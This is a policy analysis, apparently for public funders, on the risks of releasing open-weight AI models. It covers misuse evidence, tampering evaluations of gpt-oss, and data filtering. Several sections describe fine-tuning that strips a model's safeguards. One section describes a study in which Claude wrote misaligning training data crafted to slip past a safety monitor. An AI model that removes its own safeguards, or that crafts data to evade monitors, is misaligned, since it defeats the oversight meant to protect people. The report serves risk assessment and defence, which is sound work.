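How much an open model adds to misuse also depends on what it is compared with. A fraudster with an open model may be better off than one with a search engine, but no better off than one with a subscription to a closed chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues allow for both comparisons and warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards fail too. A government deciding whether to publish a model should compare publishing it with withholding it while everything else stays available.

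Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had incomplete analyses. The dangers in those studies may be real, but the studies could not show that open models had increased them. In two cases the team analyzed itself, it found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent and a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws. It also acknowledged that its method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

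### Sexual abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, has monitored AI-generated images since 2023. It assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, according to the news site bdnews24 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). That is 40% more than the 4,512 reported for all of 2025 in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which IWF recorded age and sex.

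The trend is less steady over a longer period. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) notes that the new figures cover only still images. In 2025 IWF also found 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 7,000 still images in 2024. The number of still images therefore fell by more than a third in 2025 and then rose again.

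| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,500 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not in the new figures |

IWF explains that these counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them. One report can also contain many images, and all 8,029 images and videos in 2025 came from 491 reports. The totals show that the material is common, but they are a poor guide to how fast it is growing.

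Abuse imagery was widespread before AI, and AI-generated images are still a small share of what IWF handles. But existing defences work less well against them. Platforms block many known images by checking uploads against a database, which cannot contain a newly made image. Kapoor and colleagues were already concerned in 2024 that AI images could overwhelm the police. IWF's analysts say they can often tell an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the scene never happened.

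The best evidence of what openness added comes from offenders' own discussions. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice". These models run on the offender's own computer, without a company's filters or records. Offenders could try hosted models too, but they prefer open ones because no company monitors their use. Analysts have seen some dark web forums advise members against hosted models, and even ban people who try to use them, because the company could trace users. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) also lists the anonymity of locally run models among the conditions that make offending easier.

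IWF found that one forum offered 202 adapted models in December 2025, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims. Offenders can therefore create new images of survivors many years after the abuse ended. The forums IWF examined may not represent all offenders.

IWF says the release of open models may also have contributed to the jump in videos. Several open-source video models appeared in 2025, and its analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. A change in IWF's own search patterns could have affected the count too.

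Children's own reports have increased too. Report Remove is a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software, and the figures do not separate images made with open models from those made with closed ones.

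### Deepfakes of real people

Researchers have counted the models used to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people, as well as the images themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied two sites that host image models, Hugging Face and Civitai. By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with a combined 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. The tag almost always meant that the model was for making photorealistic pictures of a real person. Some of the models depicted little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

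Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 adaptations of two families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They excluded rarely used models and labelled the rest by hand, based on their names and descriptions. About 2,000 depicted real people, and 96% of those people were women. They found no sign that any of the subjects had consented.

The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they cannot say how many images people made with the models or how many were sexual. Download counts also include repeat downloads and downloads of models that were never used. But many of the makers were open about their purpose. Of the celebrity models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", even though Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people. Few of the makers can have been motivated by tips, which totaled about $1,500 across all the models.

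Sexual deepfakes existed before open image models. Kapoor and colleagues mention pictures made in Photoshop and a Telegram bot that, researchers reported in 2020, had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models removed most of the skill still needed to make such images. One person with a modest computer and a few photographs can adapt a model to a particular woman's face, and thousands of others can then use it to make as many pictures as they like. A company running a closed service can at least block her name or close the user's account.

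A funder cannot assume that a new open model adds no harm just because an inferior one is already public. When Flux was released in August 2024, Stable Diffusion had been public for two years, so anyone who wanted to make deepfakes could already do so. Yet uploads of deepfake models to Civitai jumped that month. In the sample, deepfake versions of Flux had about 720,000 downloads on the site by December, almost as many as deepfake versions of Stable Diffusion had collected since late 2022. Some users must have switched from Stable Diffusion, and the site itself was growing, but Flux's better quality and easier customisation still seem to have attracted more misuse.

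The number of deepfake models in the sample also differed by hosting platform, with about 200 on Hugging Face and about 1,900 on Civitai. Kapoor and colleagues thought it impractical to stop the spread of general image models that can run on a laptop, but feasible to crack down on models people have adapted for abuse.

### The public grants behind Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is the closest thing to a publicly funded model with a long record of misuse, though public money paid for only part of it. Researchers at two German universities, LMU Munich and Heidelberg, and at the company Runway developed the underlying method. Such an image generator starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a picture emerges. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) greatly reduced the computation this requires by having the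 model work on a compressed version of the image, which a second component then expands to full size.

In their paper, Rombach and colleagues acknowledge public money from a German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy project on safe AI for self-driving cars, and from a grant by the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of academic research. They also warned that cheaper image generation would make it easier to produce manipulated images, and that deepfakes disproportionately affect women.

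Stable Diffusion, the model that became famous, came later. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits its development to Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, building on the earlier paper. The model was trained on the servers of Stability AI, a private start-up, according to Time Machine's *Revolutionizing AI*. LMU nevertheless describes Stable Diffusion as the work of its research group. German public grants therefore supported the method, university researchers helped turn it into a product, and a company supplied the computing power that produced the released weights.

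The German funders therefore bear much less responsibility than CSCS does for Apertus. The ministry was funding work on safer cars, and its officials could hardly have been expected to plan for celebrity deepfakes. The researchers foresaw the problem, but a general warning in a paper gave nobody the power to stop a later release.

Release conditions might not have helped much either. A condition in the grants could have covered the models that the team trained for its paper, but not a larger model trained afterwards on a company's machines, unless the funders had claimed control over everything the researchers built with the method. That would be an unusual demand of a university, and another company could still have used the published method. The case supports conditions on weights that public money directly pays for, but it also suggests that such conditions will not cover some of the most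 consequential products of public research.

### Text models altered for crime

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Such models are therefore easy to find, but many people want them for harmless reasons. A novelist may need a convincing villain, and a security researcher may need to study malicious software. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that used models without safety filters to simulate social media behavior, including toxic comments.

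A model sold for crime is better evidence of bad intentions, but it doesn't show that any crime succeeded or even that the model was open. In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, examined two chatbots marketed to criminals as WormGPT. One appeared to run on Mixtral, Mistral AI's open-weight model. The other gave buyers access to Grok, a mainstream closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and instructed it to ignore its safeguards.

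In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its code. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. PromptLock was a prototype built by researchers at New York University, and criminals had not used it. It showed that such an attack was technically possible.

A better-documented case came in July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software called LameHug that attackers had sent to government officials. LameHug used an open-weight coding model from Alibaba to write commands for collecting information from infected computers. The Ukrainian team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The open model probably added little to the attack. Writing such commands is routine for a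 professional hacker, and the software used the model through an online service run by Hugging Face, so the attackers did not have the privacy of a local copy.

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low in early 2024. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with an open model, and pointed out that defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. They said this rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The rating needs regular review as open models improve. A company with a large security team may be able to use a new model to protect itself within days, while a small hospital running old software may take years.

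### Studies of biological risk

Two studies from early 2024, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet when looking for information relevant to biological attacks. Models have since become much better at biology. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

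A model that gives correct answers may still be of limited help to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the language-model group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

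The benefit was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Current models therefore seem to help more with knowledge and planning than with manual work, though both results apply only to the models and tasks in the trials.

These trials measure how much AI helps people beyond what they can do with the internet alone. A funder also needs to know how much open weights add to existing AI services, which depends on how well those services stop misuse. In the computer-based trial, about nine in ten participants said they had little trouble getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. If closed services would give a malicious user the same help, publishing an equally capable model adds less to what that user can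 do. It could still help someone who would otherwise run into a stronger safeguard or avoid the service for fear of attracting attention.

Releasing another general-purpose text model about as capable as gpt-oss-120b, which is already public, probably adds little biological risk. A model trained on unusual scientific data could add much more, but the trials above can't show how much because no participant used such a model.

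### Harm from closed models

Some of the most serious recorded misuse has involved closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. That November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases.

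Closed image models have also caused harm on a large scale. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images on the social network X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used a broader definition than the British legal one that IWF applies, so the two organisations' figures are not comparable. But the episode shows that a poorly guarded tool available to millions of people can do more damage in a fortnight than a downloadable model that takes some effort to run.

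These cases weaken the claim that openness is the main source of danger, but they do not show that open models are safer, because misuse of open models is harder to detect. Anthropic found the attacks because they ran through its systems, and it could then close the accounts. xAI restricted Grok's image editing after a public outcry. If the hackers who used Anthropic's systems had instead run a downloaded model on their own machines, no AI company would have had records to examine, and the victims might never have learned that AI was involved.

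Misuse is easier to see with image models because the harmful images themselves circulate. Analysts can sometimes find the model's name in the data attached to a picture, although offenders can remove it. A fraudulent email or stolen password usually carries no such trace. This may be one reason the record of misuse is much stronger for open image models than for open text models. Casper and colleagues also note that many people share and modify open models, which makes their use hard to track. IWF faces a milder form of this problem, since offenders share adapted models through encrypted networks that it cannot inspect.

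A funder should therefore treat the small number of proven cases of text-model misuse as weak evidence of safety. It is still some evidence, because if open text models had caused a large wave of new crime, banks, hospitals and police forces would probably have noticed the increase, even without knowing which software was involved.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A new open model is most likely to add risk when it can do something harmful that no existing open model can. The gap between open and closed models roughly indicates how likely that is. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months. Raschka's estimate for general benchmarks is shorter, at three months.

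These figures are shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cited from work in 2024 and 2025. Different methods may explain part of the gap, since cybersecurity tests and general benchmarks measure different things. A model can also match other models on average but be well behind or ahead of them in the field that matters for a particular danger.

Suppose the best closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and open models will be able to do the same in six months. During those six months, the closed model's developer can watch for misuse, and hospitals can use the model to find and repair the flaws. A government that published an equally capable model today would give attackers unsupervised access six months early. Some hospitals would lose time they needed to make repairs, and withdrawing the weights later would not restore it.

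The size of the gap hardly matters for Apertus, which trails other open models as well as closed ones. It matters most for publicly funded projects that aim for the frontier. If EUROPA is released a few months later than planned, for example, other open models may already have the capabilities that made it risky. The estimates are a poorer guide to Genesis-Science-1, because a lead from unique scientific data might last much longer than three or seven months.

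### The record of state-funded models

There appears to be no public case of serious harm traced to Apertus, Olmo, EuroLLM, Salamandra or Falcon. This is mildly reassuring, particularly for Apertus, which has been downloaded millions of times. But criminals who wanted a capable text model could usually have chosen a better one, and if any did use one of these, probably nobody would know. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a government published a model as good as the best closed ones.

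All five are language models, for which the evidence of added harm is weakest. That evidence is strongest for open image and video generators. After seeing how people used Stable Diffusion and Flux, a government that funded such a generator could no longer say that the harm was hard to foresee.

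## Which tests to require before release

Developers usually test the version of a model that people will download. Those tests matter for the many users who never change the model, such as a patient who asks it about a medicine. They show much less about deliberate misuse, because a person who wants dangerous help can modify the weights first. A government that pays for an open-weight model therefore also needs tests of modified copies.

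### What a refusal can hide

In one test for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b long questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. A copy that the researchers had modified answered the questions and beat the experts. A funder that saw only the first score would have learned that the model refuses such questions, but not how well it could answer them.

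A tampering evaluation should cover both what information a model can already provide once it stops refusing and what more it could provide after further training in a dangerous subject. The Apertus team's published account covers only the first.

Fine-tuning is only one way to change a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists several others that developers should consider, including merging the model with another and compressing it to run on smaller machines. Many honest users make these changes. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, and warns that standard tests often miss the damage.

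Even a thorough tampering evaluation establishes only a minimum for how dangerous a model can be made. If the testers fail to make a model dangerous, somebody with better data or more patience may still succeed. The funder can make this less likely by using testers who are at least as skilled and well funded as the attackers it worries about.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, assumed a strong attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers acted as this attacker themselves, using the company's best training methods.

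OpenAI first made a copy of the model that refused almost nothing and was about as capable in general as the original. It then tried to make the model as good as possible at biology and, separately, at cybersecurity. It left out a third danger it tracks, AI that improves itself, because it judged the model to be far from that ability. OpenAI did not publish any of the modified copies.

The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a persistent user might get from the model.

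| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks rarely contain | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
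| Four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The modified model was generally the most capable open model in biology, though usually by a small margin. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The modified model improved on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and o3 did better on every test. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning good ideas too early. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for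 flaws, but the operators of a live system would probably notice them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results before it published the weights. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could modify the model to reach a level of danger the company calls High, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach that level. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already did about as well as gpt-oss.

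### Weak points in the comparison

Wallace and colleagues compared their modified version of gpt-oss with unmodified open models. They recognised that this underestimated the other models, so they probably overstated how much dangerous ability gpt-oss added. For example, suppose a new model scores 60 after tampering, while the best existing model scores 55 as released but would score 62 after the same tampering. The comparison would show the new model adding five points, even though an attacker would gain nothing from it. A funder can avoid this error by having the testers modify the best existing model too, although this means doing the work twice.

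Other weaknesses in the testing could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The specialist training data was fairly small, and the researchers gave the model only simple tools. They did not try adding back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests use harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous work, so a high score is a warning sign, not proof that someone could build a weapon.

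A funder should not assume that specialist cybersecurity training will achieve as little with a new model as it did with gpt-oss. A general weakness at long tasks held gpt-oss back, and models have become much better at such tasks since August 2025. In July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

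A public funder cannot simply copy OpenAI's testing, which was a private company's assessment of its own product. Few universities have OpenAI's training methods or a million dollars to spend on simulating an attacker. They may not need either, because the most expensive test makes sense only for a model that such an attacker would choose over other open models.

### Who has followed

Casper and colleagues checked what developers had published about the most popular open-weight models released in 2025, taking one model from each of ten leading organisations. By October of that year, only the developer of gpt-oss had reported a tampering evaluation. Six of the ten reported some effort to make the training data safer, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. The documents for several image and video generators, including Stable Diffusion and Flux, also contained no tampering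 evaluations, although offenders had already adapted these models on a large scale. Casper and colleagues note that developers may have run tests without reporting them.

Apertus 1.5 has since adopted worst-case testing in part, which puts a publicly funded model ahead of most commercial ones on this point. There is little public sign that the practice has become routine. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still argued that worst-case tests should be "a necessary step" before an open release.

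A developer that only has to report a low score after tampering may build a shallow protection against the method the testers use. Casper and colleagues warn of this and note that safeguards that withstand one kind of modification can fail against another. The funder should therefore let the testers choose the methods and keep the details from the developer until testing is finished.

### Safeguards added after training

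A tampering evaluation measures the danger that remains after an attack. A funder would also like to know which safeguards make an attack harder. Most developers add safeguards after the model has learned whatever was in its training data. They train it to refuse harmful requests or try to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself.

Researchers often measure the strength of these safeguards by how many steps of fine-tuning they withstand. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly, based on a small batch of examples. Developers often report that their new safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues report that even the best fail within several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

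Well-intentioned changes can also undo these safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a leading method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The protection quickly stopped working when the model was trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text. A public funder wants people to adapt its model, but a hospital that trains Apertus on its own records could weaken a safeguard without intending to or noticing.

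A funder should not give much weight to a refusal score or to a developer's claim that its safeguards resist tampering. It can ask for an outsider to try to remove the safeguards, and for the model to be tested again after the kind of ordinary fine-tuning the funder expects honest users to do.

### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. To test how well this works, O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the smaller Apertus model.

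The researchers wanted to remove text about areas of biology that could help someone build a weapon. A program flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen", which came to about 8% of the documents in the main training data. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The review used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

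The filtered models scored much lower on questions about the hazardous topics, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on Wikipedia did not restore the knowledge either.

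The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology in tests ranging from law and history to everyday common sense. But the strictest filter also removed many harmless scientific documents. Losing them would matter little for a translation model but a great deal for Genesis-Science-1, which is supposed to help biologists.

Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because a filtered model could use it about as well as an unfiltered one. Someone who found the right scientific papers could therefore get around some of the protection. The method that disrupts internal processing did help here, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

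The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. Someone with $10,000 could run a much longer attack. They might run out of suitable text before money, which would make controls on hazardous data more useful, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much a shortage of text would hinder an attacker.

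### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving several collections of biological text. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two did about equally well at biology, though the researchers had expected o4-mini to do better.

Halving a collection is a much weaker filter than trying to remove a subject entirely. If a fact appears in 40 documents, a model can probably learn it from 20. OpenAI's model was also far larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may need more thorough filtering, though Casper and colleagues leave that question open. They also point out that developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes the developers' results hard to compare.

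Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has done little to keep models from learning simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or very narrow scientific topics. They are unsure about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Many developers filter data for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicate passages, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of specific harms to future training. A funder that reads "we filtered the data for safety" needs to ask what the developer removed, how much, and whether anyone tested the result.

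Any requirement to filter the training data has to be set before training begins. If a filter turns out to have failed, the developer may have to train the whole model again, and no computing centre will want to pay for another 10 million GPU hours. Trying the filter on a small model first would reveal many of the problems. Filtering takes little compute by comparison. The complete filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 GPU hours, for about 550 billion tokens. At the same rate, filtering the 15 trillion tokens behind the first Apertus would take about 79,000 GPU hours, less than 1% of the compute CSCS invested.

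The filter would need adapting for a multilingual model. A list of English words would still catch the Latin name of a bacterium in a Polish paper, but it would miss most of the other terms.

### Data from outside contributors

Genesis-Science-1 will learn partly from data that outside organisations contribute. Screening those contributions for dangerous information does not show that they are safe to train on, because some training data makes a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend, even in situations unrelated to the data.

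In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether such data could get past a screen. They instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses for its own products. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded when given enough attempts.

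The researchers deliberately made the game one-sided. A real contributor would probably not have a copy of the screen to practise on, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found a similar gap in two standard screening tools, a safety classifier from Meta and a language model that scored text for harm. Two kinds of training text covered the same seven false claims, but only one kind misaligned the model. Neither tool could distinguish between them, and both rated nearly all of the text harmless. Both tools caught most of the openly bad medical advice included as a check, so they were working as intended, but they were designed to detect harmful content and the training text contained none.

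These results come from experiments, and there is no sign that anyone has tried this on a government project. The Department of Energy knows which organisations its contributors belong to, which should discourage sabotage. Knowing this would not help if a laboratory passed on a flawed collection in good faith, perhaps one that a language model wrote. Contributions to the later stages of training deserve the most care, because the worked examples used there are meant to shape how the model behaves.

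The department could train small models with and without each large contribution and compare their behavior. It could also keep its screening tools private and limit how often a contributor may resubmit rejected data, because Claude's success depended on practice. A record of which data entered at which stage would let the developer retrain without a suspect batch. The department should not base any safety decision on test tasks that contributors supply, since whoever wrote a task may have trained a model on the answer.

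### A schedule that grows with the danger

A quick comparison with the best existing open-weight models can show how much further testing a new model needs. The table gives one possible schedule, with rough estimates of time and cost.

| | Behind the best open models | About level with them | Ahead in a hazardous field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Public benchmarks | Public and private tests | The same, plus the best closed models |
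| Hazardous abilities | As built, and without refusals | Also after modest specialist training | Also after the strongest training the testers can manage |
| Languages | Native speakers check each main language | The same | The same |
| Training data | Public summary of sources and filters | Also a record of every outside contribution | Also small-model trials of large contributions |
| Outside evaluator | Reviews the developer's results | Runs its own tests on the weights | The same, with specialists in the field |
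| Decision | Written and published | Written and published | Written and published, with the evaluator's advice |
| Time | One month | Two months | Three months |
| Cost | About $100,000 | About $450,000 | $2 million to $3 million |

Apertus and the small reference models from OpenEuroLLM would probably belong in the first column. EUROPA aims to be among the best and might belong in the second. Genesis-Science-1 could need the third for some sciences and only the first for ordinary conversation, so the Department of Energy can spend most of its effort on a few fields.

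The hazardous field depends on the kind of model. For an image generator, the testers should concentrate on sexual images of real people.

The funder may have to write its own tests for a model trained on unusual scientific data. For one OpenAI test, PhD scientists described laboratory procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online, then introduced an error into each. The researchers kept 52 procedures and had 12 other experts attempt the questions for comparison. The national laboratories could write tests the same way in their own fields.

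Existing tests also need checking. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of WMDP's biology questions, which the Apertus team also used, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that other models could answer without reading them.

Language tests mainly protect ordinary users, since a determined attacker can use English. A teenager in Malta may describe a crisis in Maltese, and a safety test in English does not show how the model will respond to her. Two native speakers of each language could each spend two days testing the model's responses on health advice, self-harm, scams and abuse. For a model with 35 languages, like EuroLLM, this would cost about $56,000 at $400 per person per day.

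### Cost and who could do the work

Running the tests is cheap. AISI gave models a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At advertised prices, a long attempt cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the GLM-5.2 price, ten attempts each with a new model, a modified copy and an existing rival would cost less than $1,400.

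Specialists' time costs more. The estimates in the table assume $20,000 a month for each tester, with two testers in the first column, five in the second and ten in the third. They include about $100,000 for computing in the second column and between $1 million and $2 million in the third, in line with the budget of Wallace and colleagues' hypothetical attacker. The rest pays for the language checks and the outside evaluator. Even the most expensive schedule would cost at most 4% of the NSF's $75 million award to Ai2, and Ai2's models would probably need only the cheapest one.

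Testing need not wait for the finished model. OpenAI ran its tests on a nearly final copy of gpt-oss.

Outside evaluators can assess a model quickly. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, two government institutes, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A funder would want similar information about its own model.

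| Test | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Kimi K3 | The most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting known flaws in browser software | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

The assessment put Kimi K3 ahead of every open model then available but well behind the best closed ones. It also found that the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The institutes could advise but had no power over the release. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

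The work had limits that a funder could remove. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and AISI was still waiting for the weights so that it could test the model as it had tested others. A funder can provide the weights in advance. AISI also says that its July comparison of open models probably underestimated them slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. Neither exercise was a full tampering evaluation like OpenAI's.

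The institutes' public reports also focus on certain subjects. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, covered cybersecurity, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. A model with unusual knowledge of pathogens or explosives would need other specialists to test it. SecureBio has run biology tests for OpenAI, and the Department of Energy has its own experts. Scientists who supplied data for Genesis-Science-1 should not be its outside evaluators, but the department could ask another laboratory, CAISI or the British institute to do it.

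Both institutes concentrate on the most capable models, so smaller projects may have trouble getting their attention, and Apertus is unlikely to be a priority. European funders could share a small team that tests all their models, using the same private questions and modified copies of rival models. Testing six models a year at the first level would cost the funders about $600,000 in total, and probably less because the tests would already exist.

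### Putting the decision in writing

The funder should name the person who decides and set the criteria before the test results arrive. OpenAI's two questions are a good starting point: how dangerous could the model become after tampering, and how much would it add to what is already public? A funder needs both answers because one can support release while the other weighs against it.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5, one of the closed models that the US government had briefly kept from foreigners in June, on three new simulated networks. A government model with the same abilities would still be dangerous in absolute terms, but releasing it now would add little risk, at least in cybersecurity. Releasing it six months earlier would have added a great deal.

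A funder might reasonably publish such a model, but it would have to explain why it was releasing something that could help an attacker. The explanation should not rest on the comparison alone because, as Wallace and colleagues also warn, small increases can add up over a series of releases.

The written decision should record which models the testers used for comparison and the date of the comparison. The best open model changed at least twice between June and November 2026, so a comparison from June might make a model look riskier than it was by November. New ways of modifying models can instead make older tests understate the risk. The funder should therefore have the tests updated if the release is delayed by more than about three months.

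The document should also give the scores before and after modification, describe what the testers did not try, explain why the funder accepted the remaining risk, and include any objection from the outside evaluator. The funder should publish a summary, without the dangerous details, at least two weeks before the weights are released. This would give outside experts a chance to object before release, which they did not have with Apertus 1.5.

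## What can be monitored after release

A test before release is a forecast of how people could misuse a model. To check that forecast, a funder has to look at what happens after release. The funder cannot see how people use the model on their own computers, so it has to rely on evidence of what they do in public or on machines that someone else operates.

### Where evidence of use comes from

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the evidence into data on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. For an open-weight model, different organisations hold this evidence, and they have no duty to share it with the funder.

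| Source | Who holds it | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Hosting platforms | Requests for a model's files | Includes repeat and automatic downloads; misses copies shared elsewhere |
| Published variants | Hosting platforms | Modified models that their makers chose to share | Misses private variants and those that hide their origin |
| Public software projects | Code-sharing sites such as GitHub | Programs built on the model | Misses private code; includes abandoned projects |
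| Hosted services | Operators such as Public AI and Swisscom | Amount of use and, if the operator keeps logs, prompts | People with something to hide can run the model themselves |
| Complaints | Developers and funders | Faults that users or victims noticed | Favours obvious faults and people who know where to complain |
| Crime reports | Police, hotlines and security companies | Actual harm | Seldom identifies the model |

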